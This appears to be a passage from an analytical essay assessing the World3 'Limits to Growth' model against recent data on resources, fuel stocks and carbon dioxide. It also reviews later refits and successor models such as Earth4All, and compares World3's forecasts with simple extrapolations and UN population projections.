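The middle column assumes that use stayed at its 1970 level for 55 years. Use grew a great deal, so the true multiples are higher. The last column uses rounded reserves of 1 billion tonnes of copper, 230 million tonnes of zinc and 1.7 trillion barrels of oil. Mines now produce about 23 million tonnes of copper and 12 million tonnes of zinc a year. The world used 103 million barrels of oil a day in 2025, according to the Energy Institute.

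So the world has used up its 1970 reserves of all three and still has enough reserves to last about as long as before, or longer for oil. Each new tonne of reserves came out of the same finite stock, and companies can keep adding to reserves for a long time before that stock runs low, so these additions do not show that the ultimate resource is unlimited.

World3 is right to use a resource stock larger than most reserves. According to Turner, the team started with a stock that would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, roughly the static reserve life of iron, and also tested larger stocks, up to ten times that size. It did not add up geological estimates. At one resource unit per person, the world used about 3.7 billion units in 1970, so a 250-year supply is 925 billion. Adding the roughly 50 billion used from 1900 to 1970 gives nearly the model's starting stock of 1 trillion.

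Even iron's long reserve life understates what people can eventually extract. Doubling the stock, as in BAU2, is therefore a modest correction.

### How much fuel is left

Turner's lower estimate of the original fuel stock, 60,000 EJ, counts roughly 10,000 EJ for each of six fuels: conventional oil, conventional gas, unconventional oil, unconventional gas, high-quality coal, and uranium for ordinary reactors. He gave the total a margin of 30 per cent either way, though the estimates he collected for unconventional oil alone ranged from 10,000 to 40,000 EJ. The uncertainty in his higher estimate, 150,000 EJ, is large enough to cover conventional oil and gas as well as coal.

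The Energy Institute's figures allow these estimates to be extended to 2025. Fossil fuels supplied about 516 EJ that year, or 86 per cent of the world's energy. Assuming their use grew by 2 per cent a year to reach that level, the world has burned a little over 10,000 EJ of them since 2000. Uranium brings the total to perhaps 11,000 EJ.

| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Original stock | 60,000 EJ | 150,000 EJ |
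| Left in 1970 | 87% | 96% |
| Left in 2000 | 76% | 91% |
| Left in 2025 | about 58% | about 84% |
| Year when half is left, at 2025 use | about 2033 | about 2120 |
| Year when 34% is left, at 2025 use | about 2050 | about 2160 |

The figures for 2025 cannot be far wrong. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* reports that every energy source reached a record that year, so use over 25 years cannot have exceeded 25 times 600 EJ, or 15,000 EJ. Subtracting 15,000 EJ would still leave 51 per cent of the lower estimate.

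The last row marks the point at which industrial capital stops growing, according to World3's table for the share of capital that extraction takes. On the lower estimate, the world reaches that point in about 2050, or a few years sooner if use keeps growing. By the same table, extraction should take about 6 per cent of capital in 2025, barely more than the 5 per cent it takes while resources are plentiful. So if World3's mechanism and Turner's lower estimate are both right, the standard run is about 35 years early. On the higher estimate, fuel shortages would hardly matter this century.

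Renewable energy could make both estimates irrelevant. Turner pointed out that switching completely to solar power and other renewables would have much the same effect in World3 as an unlimited resource stock, but he doubted that renewables could supply a modern economy fast enough. In 2014 he added that replacing the world's vehicles and fuel stations would take about two decades, and that it was unclear whether the conditions for such a change were possible.

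The switch away from fossil fuels, which the standard run does not model, has since begun. In 2025, renewables were the largest source of growth in energy supply, the first time this had happened outside a recession, and solar power grew by 30 per cent. China's use of petrol and diesel has fallen for two years running. But total fossil fuel use was still rising, so depletion was still speeding up, though more slowly than it would have without renewables.

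The 86 per cent share also overstates how dependent the economy is on fossil fuels. About two-thirds of their energy is lost during combustion, according to Carbon Brief, and the Energy Institute reports that an electric vehicle needs less than a third of the energy of a comparable petrol or diesel one. Replacing fossil fuels therefore takes much less new energy than their share suggests.

### Has extraction become more expensive?

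Turner argued that a large resource stock would not prove the standard run's critics right if extracting it took too much capital. He thought people who expected a new glut of oil and gas had confused a stock with a flow, since industry depends on how fast it can get the fuel and how much machinery and energy that takes. Unconventional oil was profitable only above about $70 a barrel, which he read as a sign of the constraint that causes the collapse in World3.

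The flow of oil has held up so far. Turner cited reviews in which independent researchers generally expected oil production to peak within about a decade, or thought it had recently peaked, but oil use reached a record in 2025. The United States produced 21.1 million barrels a day, nearly as much as Saudi Arabia and Russia together.

Rising output does not settle what it costs. Besides putting the energy return on oil at 10 to 20, Turner wrote that the energy needed to extract and supply a unit of oil energy had risen almost tenfold, which sounds alarming, but the effect on what is left for everyone else is small at first:

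share of energy left for other uses = 1 − 1 / energy return

| Energy return | Energy left for other uses |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 2 | 50% |

When the energy return falls from 100 to 10, the rest of the economy loses 9 per cent of the energy produced. It loses another 40 per cent when the return falls from 10 to 2. This makes the general shape of World3's extraction curve plausible, but Turner's range lies on the flat part of the curve. It cannot show when the steep part will begin, or whether the world will switch to other sources first.

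Copper miners have moved to poorer ores since the nineteenth century, as World3 assumes. A mine has to process at least 100 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal if the ore contains 1 per cent copper, and at least 200 tonnes if it contains 0.5 per cent. Larger machines and better chemistry have made up for much of the extra work. Falling grades would confirm the model's mechanism only if the capital needed per tonne of metal also rose enough to hold back the rest of industry.

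An indirect sign of extraction drawing capital away from factories would be a fall in manufacturing's share of the economy. According to the UN Statistics Division, that share stayed at about 15.6 per cent of world output from 2015 to 2025. EFFRA's *Global Industrial Trends and Europe's Position* (2026) reports that manufacturing, mining and utilities together made up about a fifth of world output in 2024, which leaves only 4 or 5 per cent for mining and utilities.

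This evidence is rough, because mines and power stations use more capital per dollar of output than most factories, so their share of the world's capital is larger than their share of output, and not all of that capital serves extraction. Manufacturing's stable share is more informative. In the standard run, extraction costs should by now be severely constraining manufacturing, and nothing on that scale has happened.

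### Carbon dioxide as a measure of pollution

Pollution is the variable that matters most for BAU2. Turner's proxy for it, carbon dioxide above 300 parts per million (ppm), works out as:

pollution (1970 = 1) = (ppm − 300) / (325.68 − 300)

The figure of 325.68 is the 1970 average at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, from the record published by NOAA, the American oceans and atmosphere agency (2024). The table uses the same record up to 2020 and, for 2025, the world average of 426.8 ppm from the World Meteorological Organization's *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026). The two series differ slightly, but an error of 1 ppm would change the result by only 0.04.

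| Year | Carbon dioxide (ppm) | Pollution, counting from 300 ppm | Pollution, counting from 280 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 325.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2000 | 369.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 2010 | 390.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 2020 | 414.2 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 2025 | 426.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

By Turner's measure, pollution in 2025 was nearly five times its 1970 level, and it was still rising in 2026. NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* (2026) gives a CO2 concentration of 431.44 ppm at Mauna Loa for June, 1.8 ppm more than a year earlier.

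Pollution in the standard run was already at 3.1 in 2000 and growing 80 per cent faster than the real series. Even if it had not sped up after that, it would have reached about 6 by 2025. In 2008 Turner expected the gap to close, because new research suggested that greenhouse gas emissions could double by 2030. That would have required growth of more than 3 per cent a year, but carbon dioxide emissions from energy grew by only 1.1 per cent in 2025.

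BAU2's fixed ratio of pollution to resource use no longer quite holds for energy. Energy supply grew by 1.7 per cent in 2025 and emissions from energy by 1.1 per cent, so emissions per unit of energy fell by about 0.6 per cent. The UN Statistics Division reports that solar, wind and nuclear power, electric vehicles and heat pumps added since 2019 prevented about 3 billion tonnes of emissions in 2025, equal to 8 per cent of the total from energy. But the fall in emissions per unit of energy is far too small to stop carbon dioxide from accumulating. If emissions kept growing by 1.1 per cent a year, they would double in just over 60 years.

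Turner acknowledged that carbon dioxide is an imperfect proxy for persistent pollution. Ideally, he wrote, one would add up all persistent pollutants, including heavy metals, radioactive waste and long-lived organic chemicals, and weight each by how long it lasts and how much harm it does. He could not find long enough global series for most of them. Governments have banned or restricted several of the pollutants that worried people in the 1970s, such as DDT, leaded petrol and the gases that destroy ozone. They have controlled carbon dioxide much less successfully, so using it as the proxy probably favours World3.

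Carbon dioxide also has longer-lasting effects than the pollution in World3. When pollution in the model is at five times its 1970 level, half of it breaks down in less than two years. The WMO says carbon dioxide will affect the climate for decades and even centuries.

Absorption is harder to compare. World3 assumes that nature absorbs a smaller share of pollution as the amount grows. About half of the carbon dioxide that people emit each year stays in the air, and land and oceans take up the rest. The figures for 2025 fit this, with an increase of 2.8 ppm, or about 22 billion tonnes, against total emissions that the Energy Institute puts at 41 billion. Xinhua's *Greenhouse gas levels reach record high in 2025* (2026) reports that the yearly increase tripled from 0.8 ppm in the 1960s to 2.4 ppm in the decade to 2020. Rising emissions alone can explain this. But the increase was exceptionally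 large in 2023–24, when a strong El Niño weakened absorption by land. A WMO scientist also warned of a growing risk that the oceans will take up less. World3's assumption could therefore still prove right for carbon dioxide.

### The model's damage curve and the climate

The same formula can convert World3's pollution levels into carbon dioxide to compare the harm. The last two columns come from the model's curves, assuming soil takes eight years to recover.

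| Pollution (1970 = 1) | Equivalent carbon dioxide | Effect on life expectancy | Soil fertility left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 326 ppm | −0.1% | 93% |
| 4.9 (2025) | 427 ppm | −0.5% | 72% |
| 10 | 557 ppm | −1% | 56% |
| 16 | 711 ppm | −2% | 36% |
| 40 | 1,327 ppm | −10% | 20% |

Turner thought the model's health curve matched the concerns of climate scientists, since in both, harm is small at first and much greater later, but the levels at which harm occurs differ. He cited scientists who placed the threshold for dangerous climate change at a further warming of 1°C, or of 2°C or more, and wrote that a doubling of carbon dioxide by 2050 might bring 2°C. At about that concentration, 557 ppm, lives in World3 are only 1 per cent shorter. The model's health effects become serious only at higher concentrations, which the world may never reach.

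The curve seems too harsh for soil. It implies that soils have lost more than a fifth of their fertility since 1970, yet food per person was still rising slowly in the latest data Herrington used. Farmers may have hidden some damage by using more fertiliser, and well-fed societies in the model also repair their soil faster. But pollution in World3 poisons soil directly, whereas carbon dioxide harms crops through heat, drought and storms, and by itself helps many plants grow.

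In BAU2, pollution ruins farmland and so brings down industrial output in the 2030s. If the amount of carbon dioxide above 300 ppm keeps growing at 2.4 per cent a year, its average rate since 2000, it will not reach 16 times its 1970 level until about 2074. A pollution crisis in the 2030s would therefore require either that carbon dioxide harm farming much more than World3 assumes at the same level, or that another pollutant cause the crisis.

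World3 also understates how long some pollution would last after a collapse. Turner remarked that the standard run's collapse would naturally resolve the pollution problem, though hardly in an ideal way. That is true of pollution that breaks down within a few years, but most of the warming from carbon dioxide would outlast the industry that caused it. A shrinking population would therefore have to grow its food in a climate that was not recovering.

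## Revised versions, refitted versions and successor models

Industry kept growing past the date when it declines in the standard run. One response is to correct the model's parameters and run it again. The original team did this twice, and other researchers have done it several times since, most recently in 2026. Some refitted versions match past data more closely than the original does. But the data they use provide almost no information about the parameters that end growth, so their forecasts of collapse are no more reliable than the old ones.

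### The revisions of 1992 and 2004

For *Beyond the Limits* (1992), the team changed seven parameters and the way technology improves, producing the version researchers call World3-91. In the 1972 runs, technology improved once, in 1975, by an amount the team had chosen. In the revised model, a gap between actual and desired conditions triggers continuing improvement. Wolfram lists the desired conditions in World3-03 as pollution at 1.2 times its 1970 level, resource use of 4.8 billion units a year (about 1.3 times the 1970 figure), and twice the subsistence amount of food. This mechanism is off in the business-as-usual run.

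In *Understanding Global Systems Today* (2015), Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues explain that cleaner and more efficient methods also raise the capital-output ratio, so the same factories produce less. In World3-03, this loss of output depends on the technology industry has installed rather than on all the technology available. Nebel dates the whole mechanism to the 2004 version, though the World3 team had already used it in 1992.

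The 2004 version added two indicators, human welfare and the ecological footprint, which summarise a run's results without affecting them. Human welfare is the average of indices of life expectancy, education and income. The model derives the education and income indices from economic output. The ecological footprint is the sum of farmland, built-up land and the land that would be needed to absorb pollution.

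The revisions hardly changed when growth ends. The table gives the dates at which industrial output peaks, as read by Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*

| Version | Business as usual | With twice the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 book | 2010 | 2025 |
| 1974 technical report | about 2018 | about 2035 |
| World3-03 (2004) | about 2020 | about 2035 |

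The date in the first row is probably too early, because Turner put the fall in output per head in the 1972 run at about 2015, and total output cannot peak before output per head while population is still growing. A commentary in Resilience puts the start of industrial decline in the standard run in the mid-2020s. Readings of the same run therefore differ by about as much as the results of different versions of the model.

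The cause of collapse in each run also stayed the same: scarce resources in business as usual, and pollution in BAU2, the run with twice the resources. But the authors' view of the real world changed. According to Meadows and colleagues, the one major new finding of the 1992 book was that humanity had already overshot the Earth's limits. Growth can continue after overshoot, as it did for three years in the earlier example of the deer herd. Randers later concluded, in a passage that Pasqualino and colleagues quote, that the world had more fossil fuel than it could burn without serious climate change, and that "the most pressing limit seems to be on the emission side". BAU2 is therefore closer than business as usual to what the authors now fear.

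### Programs for running World3

Anyone with a computer can now run the model. The team wrote the 2004 version for the commercial program STELLA and supplied it on a CD, and others have since rewritten it.

| Program | Language or software | Version of the model |
|---|---|---|
| PyWorld3 | Python | 1974 report |
| PyWorld3-03 | Python | 2004 |
| World3-03 Edited | Vensim, a system dynamics program | 2004, adapted for comparison with recent data |
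| Wolfram's copy | Modelica, a simulation language | 2004 |
| WorldDynamics | Julia | 1974 report |

PyWorld3 can be installed as a package, and Nebel's group published the code for PyWorld3-03. The Vensim files come from *World3-03 Edited*, by Jones and Pasqualino (2019).

PyWorld3 differs slightly from the version behind the 1972 book because it follows the 1974 report, which changed some numbers and a little of the structure. Wolfram's copy of World3 differs from the graphs in the 2004 book because it calculates time steps differently, and because the STELLA version rounded population to whole numbers and some other variables to two decimal places.

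*Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact* (2025) added data centres to World3-03 as a source of pollution and reported that the model's behaviour changed as expected. This shows that the model can accommodate such an addition, but it is weak evidence of data centres' real effect, because the simulated effect depends on the numbers entered for them.

### Refitting the years of growth

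Pasqualino and colleagues used data from 1995 to 2012 to find out how the world economy had diverged from the one in the model. They started from the run with twice the resources and compared it with figures for industrial output, service output, population, the birth rate, life expectancy and arable land.

They first switched off the limits, setting resource use and pollution to zero. They then identified the 16 parameters that affected the match with the data and adjusted these in three groups (economic, agricultural and social) until the model followed all six series. Finally, they switched the limits back on and repeated the process.

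| Parameter | World3-03 | Refitted without limits | Refitted with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial capital per dollar of yearly output | $3 | $3.64 | $3.64 |
| Service capital per dollar of yearly output | $1 | $0.58 | $0.58 |
| Investment in services (model's own rule = 1) | 1 | 2.07 | 2.02 |
| Life of service capital | 20 years | 24.1 years | 24.0 years |
| Basic number of children wanted | 3.8 | 3.42 | 3.48 |
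| Delay before family norms adjust | 20 years | 26 years | 28 years |

The world invested about twice as much in services as the team had assumed, and each dollar of service capital produced over 70 per cent more. Industry had become less productive per dollar of capital. Under the growth formula given earlier, raising the capital-output ratio from 3 to 3.64 cuts the growth of industrial capital from about 4 to about 2 per cent a year.

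Pasqualino and colleagues interpret this lower productivity as a sign that industry had invested more than expected in reducing pollution and saving resources. That is possible, but they cannot establish it from their data, because they kept the life of industrial capital and the share of output that people consume at their old values, and a change in either could also have slowed growth. For example, reinvesting 29 per cent of output instead of 35 has the same effect in the formula.

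Pasqualino and colleagues' finding that farming had become more productive is also uncertain. They estimated that 35 per cent of food is lost to waste or to other uses of the land, against 10 per cent in the original model. At the higher rate, farms have to grow 38 per cent more to supply the same amount of food. They acknowledge that this different way of counting losses could explain the result.

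The most useful result is that the economic parameters in the last two columns are almost the same, whether or not resources and pollution can limit growth. Data from 1995 to 2012 therefore fit a world with limits about as well as one without them. Pasqualino and colleagues did not run their version into the future because they knew that no data on the physical limits existed.

### Nebel's refit

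Nebel and three colleagues at a renewable energy institute in Cologne made a forecast. They varied 35 parameters of World3-03 to find the combination that best matched eight series of data. Most series covered the last 50 years, but the one for services covered 30.

For population, human welfare and the ecological footprint, they compared the model's values directly with the data. The other five series have different units or starting levels, so they compared yearly percentage changes instead. They then calculated the NRMSD for each variable, multiplied it by a weight that reflected how accurate they thought the data were, and averaged the results:

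total error = average of (weight × NRMSD)

The computer began with the BAU2 settings. It varied each parameter in turn from half to one and a half times its original value, in 60 steps, and ran the whole model for each value. It kept the change that reduced the total error most, then began again from the improved set, searching more closely around the best values. If the best value lay at the edge of a range, it widened the range. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 rounds.

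| Variable | Data | Weight | BAU | BAU2 | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Population | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Industrial output | Industrial production index | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.55 | 0.47 |
| Food per head | Calories per person | 0.7 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Pollution | Carbon dioxide in the air | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Resources | Fossil fuel use | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
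| Services per head | Education index | 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.62 |
| Human welfare | Human Development Index | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Ecological footprint | Ecological footprint | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Total | | | 0.332 | 0.347 | 0.272 |

The total error fell by 18 per cent compared with BAU. The match improved most for industry, pollution and services. It worsened for food and resources, and the error for human welfare doubled. Totals calculated from the weights and individual errors would be 0.338, 0.367 and 0.281, slightly higher than the published ones but in the same order.

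BAU scored a little better than BAU2, whereas Herrington had found BAU2 the better match. The total error is a poor way to decide which fits better, because errors in yearly changes are much larger than errors in levels. If food per head grows by 0.5 per cent a year and the model shows 1 per cent, the error in the change is 100 per cent, although the levels differ by only about 5 per cent after ten years. As a result, food accounts for a third of the refitted model's total error and population for less than 1 per cent, even though population has the highest weight.

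Nebel's group tried two other sets of weights. Both gave a higher total error, which the group took as a sign that its own weights were reasonable. But totals calculated with different weights aren't comparable, since doubling every weight would double the total without changing the model.

### The refitted parameters

The published list contains 21 changed parameters. Some of them have values that could not occur in the real world.

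| Parameter | Original value | Refitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Life of industrial capital | 14 years (Nebel lists 2) | 15.2 years |
| Delay before pollution does harm | 20 years | 116 years |
| Starting stock of resources | 1 trillion units | 1.3 trillion units |
| Share of people aged 15 to 64 in the labour force | 75% | 102% |
| Delay before health services take effect | 20 years | 38 years |
| Delay before family norms adjust | 20 years | 13 years |
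| Time to notice a food shortage | 2 years | 0.6 years |
| Time to develop land for cities and industry | 10 years | 0.5 years |
| Land that could be farmed | 3.2 billion hectares | 4.2 billion hectares |

The search set the labour force at 102 per cent of the people who could belong to it, which is impossible. This error probably has little effect on the forecast, since labour limits output in World3 only when there are more jobs than workers. But it shows that the search had no realistic upper limit for this parameter, and the same may be true of parameters that affect the forecast more.

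The entry for industrial capital contains a different mistake. Nebel gives the original life of a factory as 2 years and reports an increase of 662 per cent, the largest change, which the paper's abstract also highlights. The original value is 14 years, according to Wolfram's *S_Avg_Life_Ind_Cap*, which cites the relevant page of the 1974 report, so the real increase is about 9 per cent. Farm inputs do last 2 years in the model, and Nebel's group may have confused the two. The BAU run in the comparison is very unlikely to have used a factory life of 2 years, because half of all factories would then wear out each year and industrial capital would shrink by almost 40 per cent a year.

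Two of the refitted delays are shorter than the one-year steps in which Nebel's group ran the model. The model calculates how much urban land to add per year by dividing the shortfall by the development time. With a development time of 0.53 years, it would add 189 per cent of the missing land in a single step.

The pollution delay matters most for the forecast. Nebel's table puts it at 116 years, though the text says 111.8. When emissions grow at a steady rate g, the model's three-stage delay of T years lets through this fraction of current emissions:

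fraction arriving = 1 / (1 + g × T / 3)³

If emissions grow by 4 per cent a year, the pollution appearing each year equals about half of current emissions with a delay of 20 years, but only 6 per cent with a delay of 116 years. The refit largely removes pollution as a cause of collapse in the coming decades. Yet it uses carbon dioxide as its measure of pollution, and carbon dioxide enters the air as soon as people emit it. A delay of more than a century therefore does not describe how the gas behaves, although it may help the model's curve match the carbon dioxide record.

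Pasqualino's earlier refit lengthened the delay in family norms to 26–28 years, while Nebel's shortened it to 13. The two studies used different data and periods, but their disagreement suggests that neither really measured how quickly people change their minds about family size.

### The forecast of collapse by 2030

In the refitted run, industrial output peaks higher and earlier than in BAU, at about the time Nebel's group was writing. Food and population peak a few years later than in BAU and at higher levels. The pollution peak moves about 50 years into the future, but Nebel's group describes it as lower than before in two passages and higher in another. The group concludes that resource depletion will cause a connected collapse between 2024 and 2030.

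The group also writes that nobody can rely on the timing of the peak, because resources and pollution are the hardest variables to compare with data. Like the original team, it considers the model valid only while the curves are rising. These warnings are sensible but difficult to reconcile with a forecast that specifies a seven-year period.

The group's own tests show why the date is so uncertain. The initial stock of resources largely determines when growth ends, and its fitted value depended on where the search started. A search that began with the original stock ended slightly below it, while one that began with twice that amount ended between the two, with a slightly smaller total error. The search moves from each set of numbers to a better one nearby, so it can stop at a set that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Nebel's group acknowledges this but is reassured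 that every version it tested still collapsed. However, those versions all had the same equations, as in the earlier sensitivity tests.

The forecast was already wrong about industry, which was supposed to decline first but was still growing in 2025. Nebel's group had pointed to falls in the Human Development Index and the education index, and to the higher death rate of 2020, as signs that the turning point had arrived. The pandemic is a simpler explanation, since life expectancy has recovered. The rest of the forecast cannot be settled until 2030.

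### Refits since 2023

In a January 2026 guest post on the blog The Seneca Effect, Warm entered Nebel's parameters into PyWorld3-03 and obtained the same graphs. They showed industrial output collapsing in 2025 or earlier, which had not happened. Warm blamed the data for 2020 to 2022, which the pandemic had distorted, and adjusted only the starting stock of resources until industrial output matched the world's production of motor vehicles. The best value was 1.55 trillion units instead of 1.3 trillion. With that value, industrial output peaks at about the time Warm was writing, and population starts to fall around 2030.

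Warm checked the new value with Hubbert linearisation, which estimates how much of a fuel people will ever extract. The method divides each year's production by all production to date and plots the result against that total. If the points fall on a straight line, the line reaches zero at the final total. For all fossil fuels this gave 2.05 trillion tonnes. Separate estimates for China and the rest of the world were 0.25 and 1.55 trillion tonnes, or 1.8 trillion together.

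The match between 1.55 trillion tonnes and 1.55 trillion resource units is a coincidence. World3's resource units include metals and don't correspond to a fixed weight of fuel. Warm admits to being unsure whether the two are equivalent. The method also assumes that production will rise and fall in a regular curve, and a new source such as shale oil can change the answer. Motor vehicles are not a good proxy for all industry either, since people can buy fewer cars and more of other things.

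Warm also tried three resource values and found that vehicle production could follow the curve from any of them, depending on what happens from 2026 to 2028. By the formula for growing use, raising the assumed stock from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion units makes it last only about four years longer at 4 per cent growth. If industry keeps growing, someone could raise the assumed stock a little further in 2030 and again forecast a peak within a few years.

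A larger study avoids forecasting a date. In *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models*, Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard (2026) adjusted 54 parameters to match 22 data series from 1960 to 2020. They rewrote World3 so that a computer could calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjust all the parameters at once to reduce it. To allow this, they replaced the sharp corners in the model's table functions with smooth curves. They started the search from 15 sets of parameter values and from the business-as-usual values.

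The search that began with the original values ended with an error of 0.826, and the best of the others with 0.803, so quite different starting points led to almost equally good results. Both errors were measured after fitting and do not show how well the unfitted model did. Population and life expectancy came within 5 or 6 per cent of the data, partly because 14 of the 22 series concerned population. The model's industrial output per head still grew too slowly after 2000. Costa-Alves and colleagues attribute this to the fixed capital-output ratio, which does not allow productivity to rise steadily. However, they compared the model's output with GDP per worker, which includes services, so part of the gap could come from the comparison.

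The most important finding of the newest refit is that pollution's effect on deaths could not be estimated from the data, because pollution in the model had not yet reached the level at which it starts to matter. The study left resources out of the fit and took the initial stock from proved reserves. It therefore had to rely on assumptions for both pollution and resources, the two causes that end growth in World3.

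Costa-Alves and colleagues then used their version to search by computer for better ways to divide industrial output between farming, services, consumption and new factories from 2000 to 2100, aiming for high human welfare and a small ecological footprint. An intermediate policy achieved about half of the possible reduction in the footprint and kept more than nine-tenths of the welfare. All the best policies involved less investment in industry than business as usual. The researchers do not recommend these policies to governments, because they consider World3 too coarse to guide practical decisions. It has no regions, for example, and no details of energy technology.

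### Slow decline in *2052* and Earth4All

Refitting changes World3's numbers but keeps its equations. Randers took a different approach in *2052* (2012), a forecast of what he thought would happen over the next 40 years. He treated several regions separately and included renewable energy. Warm reports that Randers expected fossil fuel use to peak in 2030 and industrial production in about 2045, with many curves flattening and falling slowly.

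The decline is gentler in *2052* than in the standard run because fossil fuel use falls as people switch to renewables. In the standard run, a shortage forces industry to shrink. The switch costs money but does not leave industry without energy.

Randers's dates for fuel and industry are still in the future, but his population forecast was too low. He expected population to peak at about 8.1 billion in the early 2040s, and it had already passed that figure by July 2026. He was right that growth would slow, but he expected it to stop too early, even though he forecast regions separately.

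Ten years later Randers helped to write *Earth for All* (2022), the main book of Earth4All, an initiative that the Club of Rome runs with research institutes in Potsdam and Stockholm and a Norwegian business school. The initiative's computer model still uses system dynamics and has a global version and a regional one. According to Nebel, it differs from World3 mainly in its regional detail, its measure of inequality and social tension, and its greater attention to the causes and effects of climate change.

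The book describes two scenarios. In "Too Little Too Late", governments continue roughly as before. The effects of climate change get worse, social tension rises, and wellbeing declines over the century. In "Giant Leap", governments act quickly to end poverty, reduce inequality, empower women, and change how the world produces food and energy. Temperatures then stabilise and wellbeing rises. The book warns that the first scenario could lead to social breakdown, but the world economy does not suddenly collapse in either one.

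This difference from World3 comes mostly from the equations. Earth4All has no single stock of irreplaceable resources that diverts capital from factories as it runs down. It calculates output from capital and labour, and warming causes damage gradually, for instance by raising the death rate. Poor policies therefore make life worse over decades without bringing industry to a halt. Neither result is strong evidence about whether a collapse will happen, because each follows largely from what the modellers assumed about resources. But one of the people who built World3 now prefers the assumption that people can replace fossil fuels, and the recent growth of renewable energy supports that assumption.

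Earth4All's population forecast seems optimistic. In 2023 the initiative projected a peak of 8.8 billion around the middle of the century, while the UN projects 10.3 billion in the 2080s. For population to peak at 8.8 billion, its present growth rate would have to fall steadily to zero by about 2040. In the "Giant Leap" scenario, population falls to about 6 billion by 2100, roughly its level in 2000. The decline comes from smaller families rather than more deaths.

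## World3 against simple extrapolation and rival forecasts

A forecast can come close to the truth without showing any skill. Anyone who predicts no snow in Cairo tomorrow will almost certainly be right, but so will someone who knows nothing about meteorology and has only looked at last year's weather. Forecasters therefore compare a forecast with a baseline, a simple rule such as "nothing changes" or "the recent trend continues":

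skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast scores 1, one that does only as well as the simple rule scores 0, and one that does worse than the rule scores below 0. Turner and Herrington compared World3's runs only with data and with one another, so their results don't show whether a straight-line extrapolation would have done as well as the model.

### Population

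In 1970, the two obvious rules for extrapolating world population were to assume that it would keep growing by the same percentage each year or by the same number of people. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects as Assessed in 1968* (1973) put the population at 3.29 billion in 1965 and 3.63 billion in 1970, an increase of about 2 per cent, or 69 million people, a year. Current UN figures, which nobody had at the time, put the 1970 population at 3.69 billion and its growth at 2.06 per cent, or 76 million people, a year. The table applies both rules to both sets of figures.

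| Population in billions | 2000 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentage growth, current figures | 6.85 | 10.34 | 11.70 |
| Same yearly increase, current figures | 5.97 | 7.49 | 7.95 |
| Same percentage growth, figures of the time | 6.59 | 9.79 | 11.03 |
| Same yearly increase, figures of the time | 5.69 | 7.06 | 7.47 |
| World3, standard run | about 6 | 7 to 7.4 | 7 to 7.6 |
| UN estimate or projection | 6.17 | 7.89 | 8.30 |

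The standard run easily beats a forecast of constant percentage growth, which is about a third too high by 2026 even with the figures available at the time. A forecast that adds the same amount each year is much harder to beat. With the figures available at the time and the middle of the run's ranges, the run's skill against this second forecast falls from 0.65 in 2000 to about 0.2 in 2020 and −0.2 in 2026, where a negative score means the run does worse. With current figures, its skill is only 0.15 in 2000 and well below zero after that.

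Assuming the same increase every year works so well because the growth rate fell about as fast as the population rose. The world added 76 million people in 1970, 83 million in 2000 and 69 million in 2026. Few people would have expected this in 1970, when the yearly increase had been rising for decades. The Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, points out in an essay that a trend may look straight only because of the scale the analyst chose. Constant percentage growth, for example, is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Because choosing the better rule takes hindsight, the fairest conclusion is that World3 did about as well as assuming a constant yearly increase and far better than assuming constant percentage growth.

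The UN calculated another baseline, in which women in poorer countries kept having as many children as in 1965. Adding the UN's projection for richer countries gives a world population of 7.8 billion in 2000. This is less accurate than either simple rule, because death rates were falling, so growth would have sped up under this assumption.

### Industry

World3 did better on industry before 2000 than afterwards. Kahn and Martel (1974), in *Hudson Standard World #1*, report that world output grew by 5 per cent a year from 1950 to 1970, or about 3 per cent per head. At that pace, industrial output per head would have risen 2.4-fold between 1970 and 2000. In the standard run, it rises by only 63 per cent between 1970 and its peak in 2015, and Turner found the run about 5 per cent above the data in 2000. Extending the post-war trend would therefore have given a figure more than 50 per cent too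 high. The comparison is rough because world output includes services, but the difference is large enough to show that World3 had real forecasting skill.

After 2015 the run did worse than a forecast of no change. Manufacturing per head rose by 18 per cent from 2015 to 2025, so a no-change forecast would have been about 15 per cent too low. The run must be further off, because its output per head falls. World3 was therefore useful for forecasting that growth would slow, but not when it would end.

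### UN projections around 1970

UN demographers were the main professional forecasters of population. The UN's *World Population Totals for 1980* lists the population that each UN revision projected for later years. *Global Models, World Futures, and Public Policy* (1982), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, gives figures for the world models. The last column uses the current UN estimate of 6.17 billion.

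| Forecast | Population in 2000 (billions) | Difference from current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| UN, 1963 | 6.13 | −1% |
| UN, 1968 | 6.49 | +5% |
| World3, standard run | about 6 | −3% |
| UN, 1973 | 6.25 | +1% |
| Mesarovic–Pestel model | 6.4 | +4% |
| Bariloche model | 6.4 | +4% |

World3's forecast of world population in 2000 was more accurate than the UN projection that was newest when the team was working, but not more accurate than the ones before and after it. Most of these forecasts differ too little to rank, because the estimate for 2000 has changed. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) used 6.06 billion and found that every UN projection it examined had been too high, the 1968 one by 7 per cent. The estimate has since risen by nearly 2 per cent, so the 1963 projection is now slightly too low.

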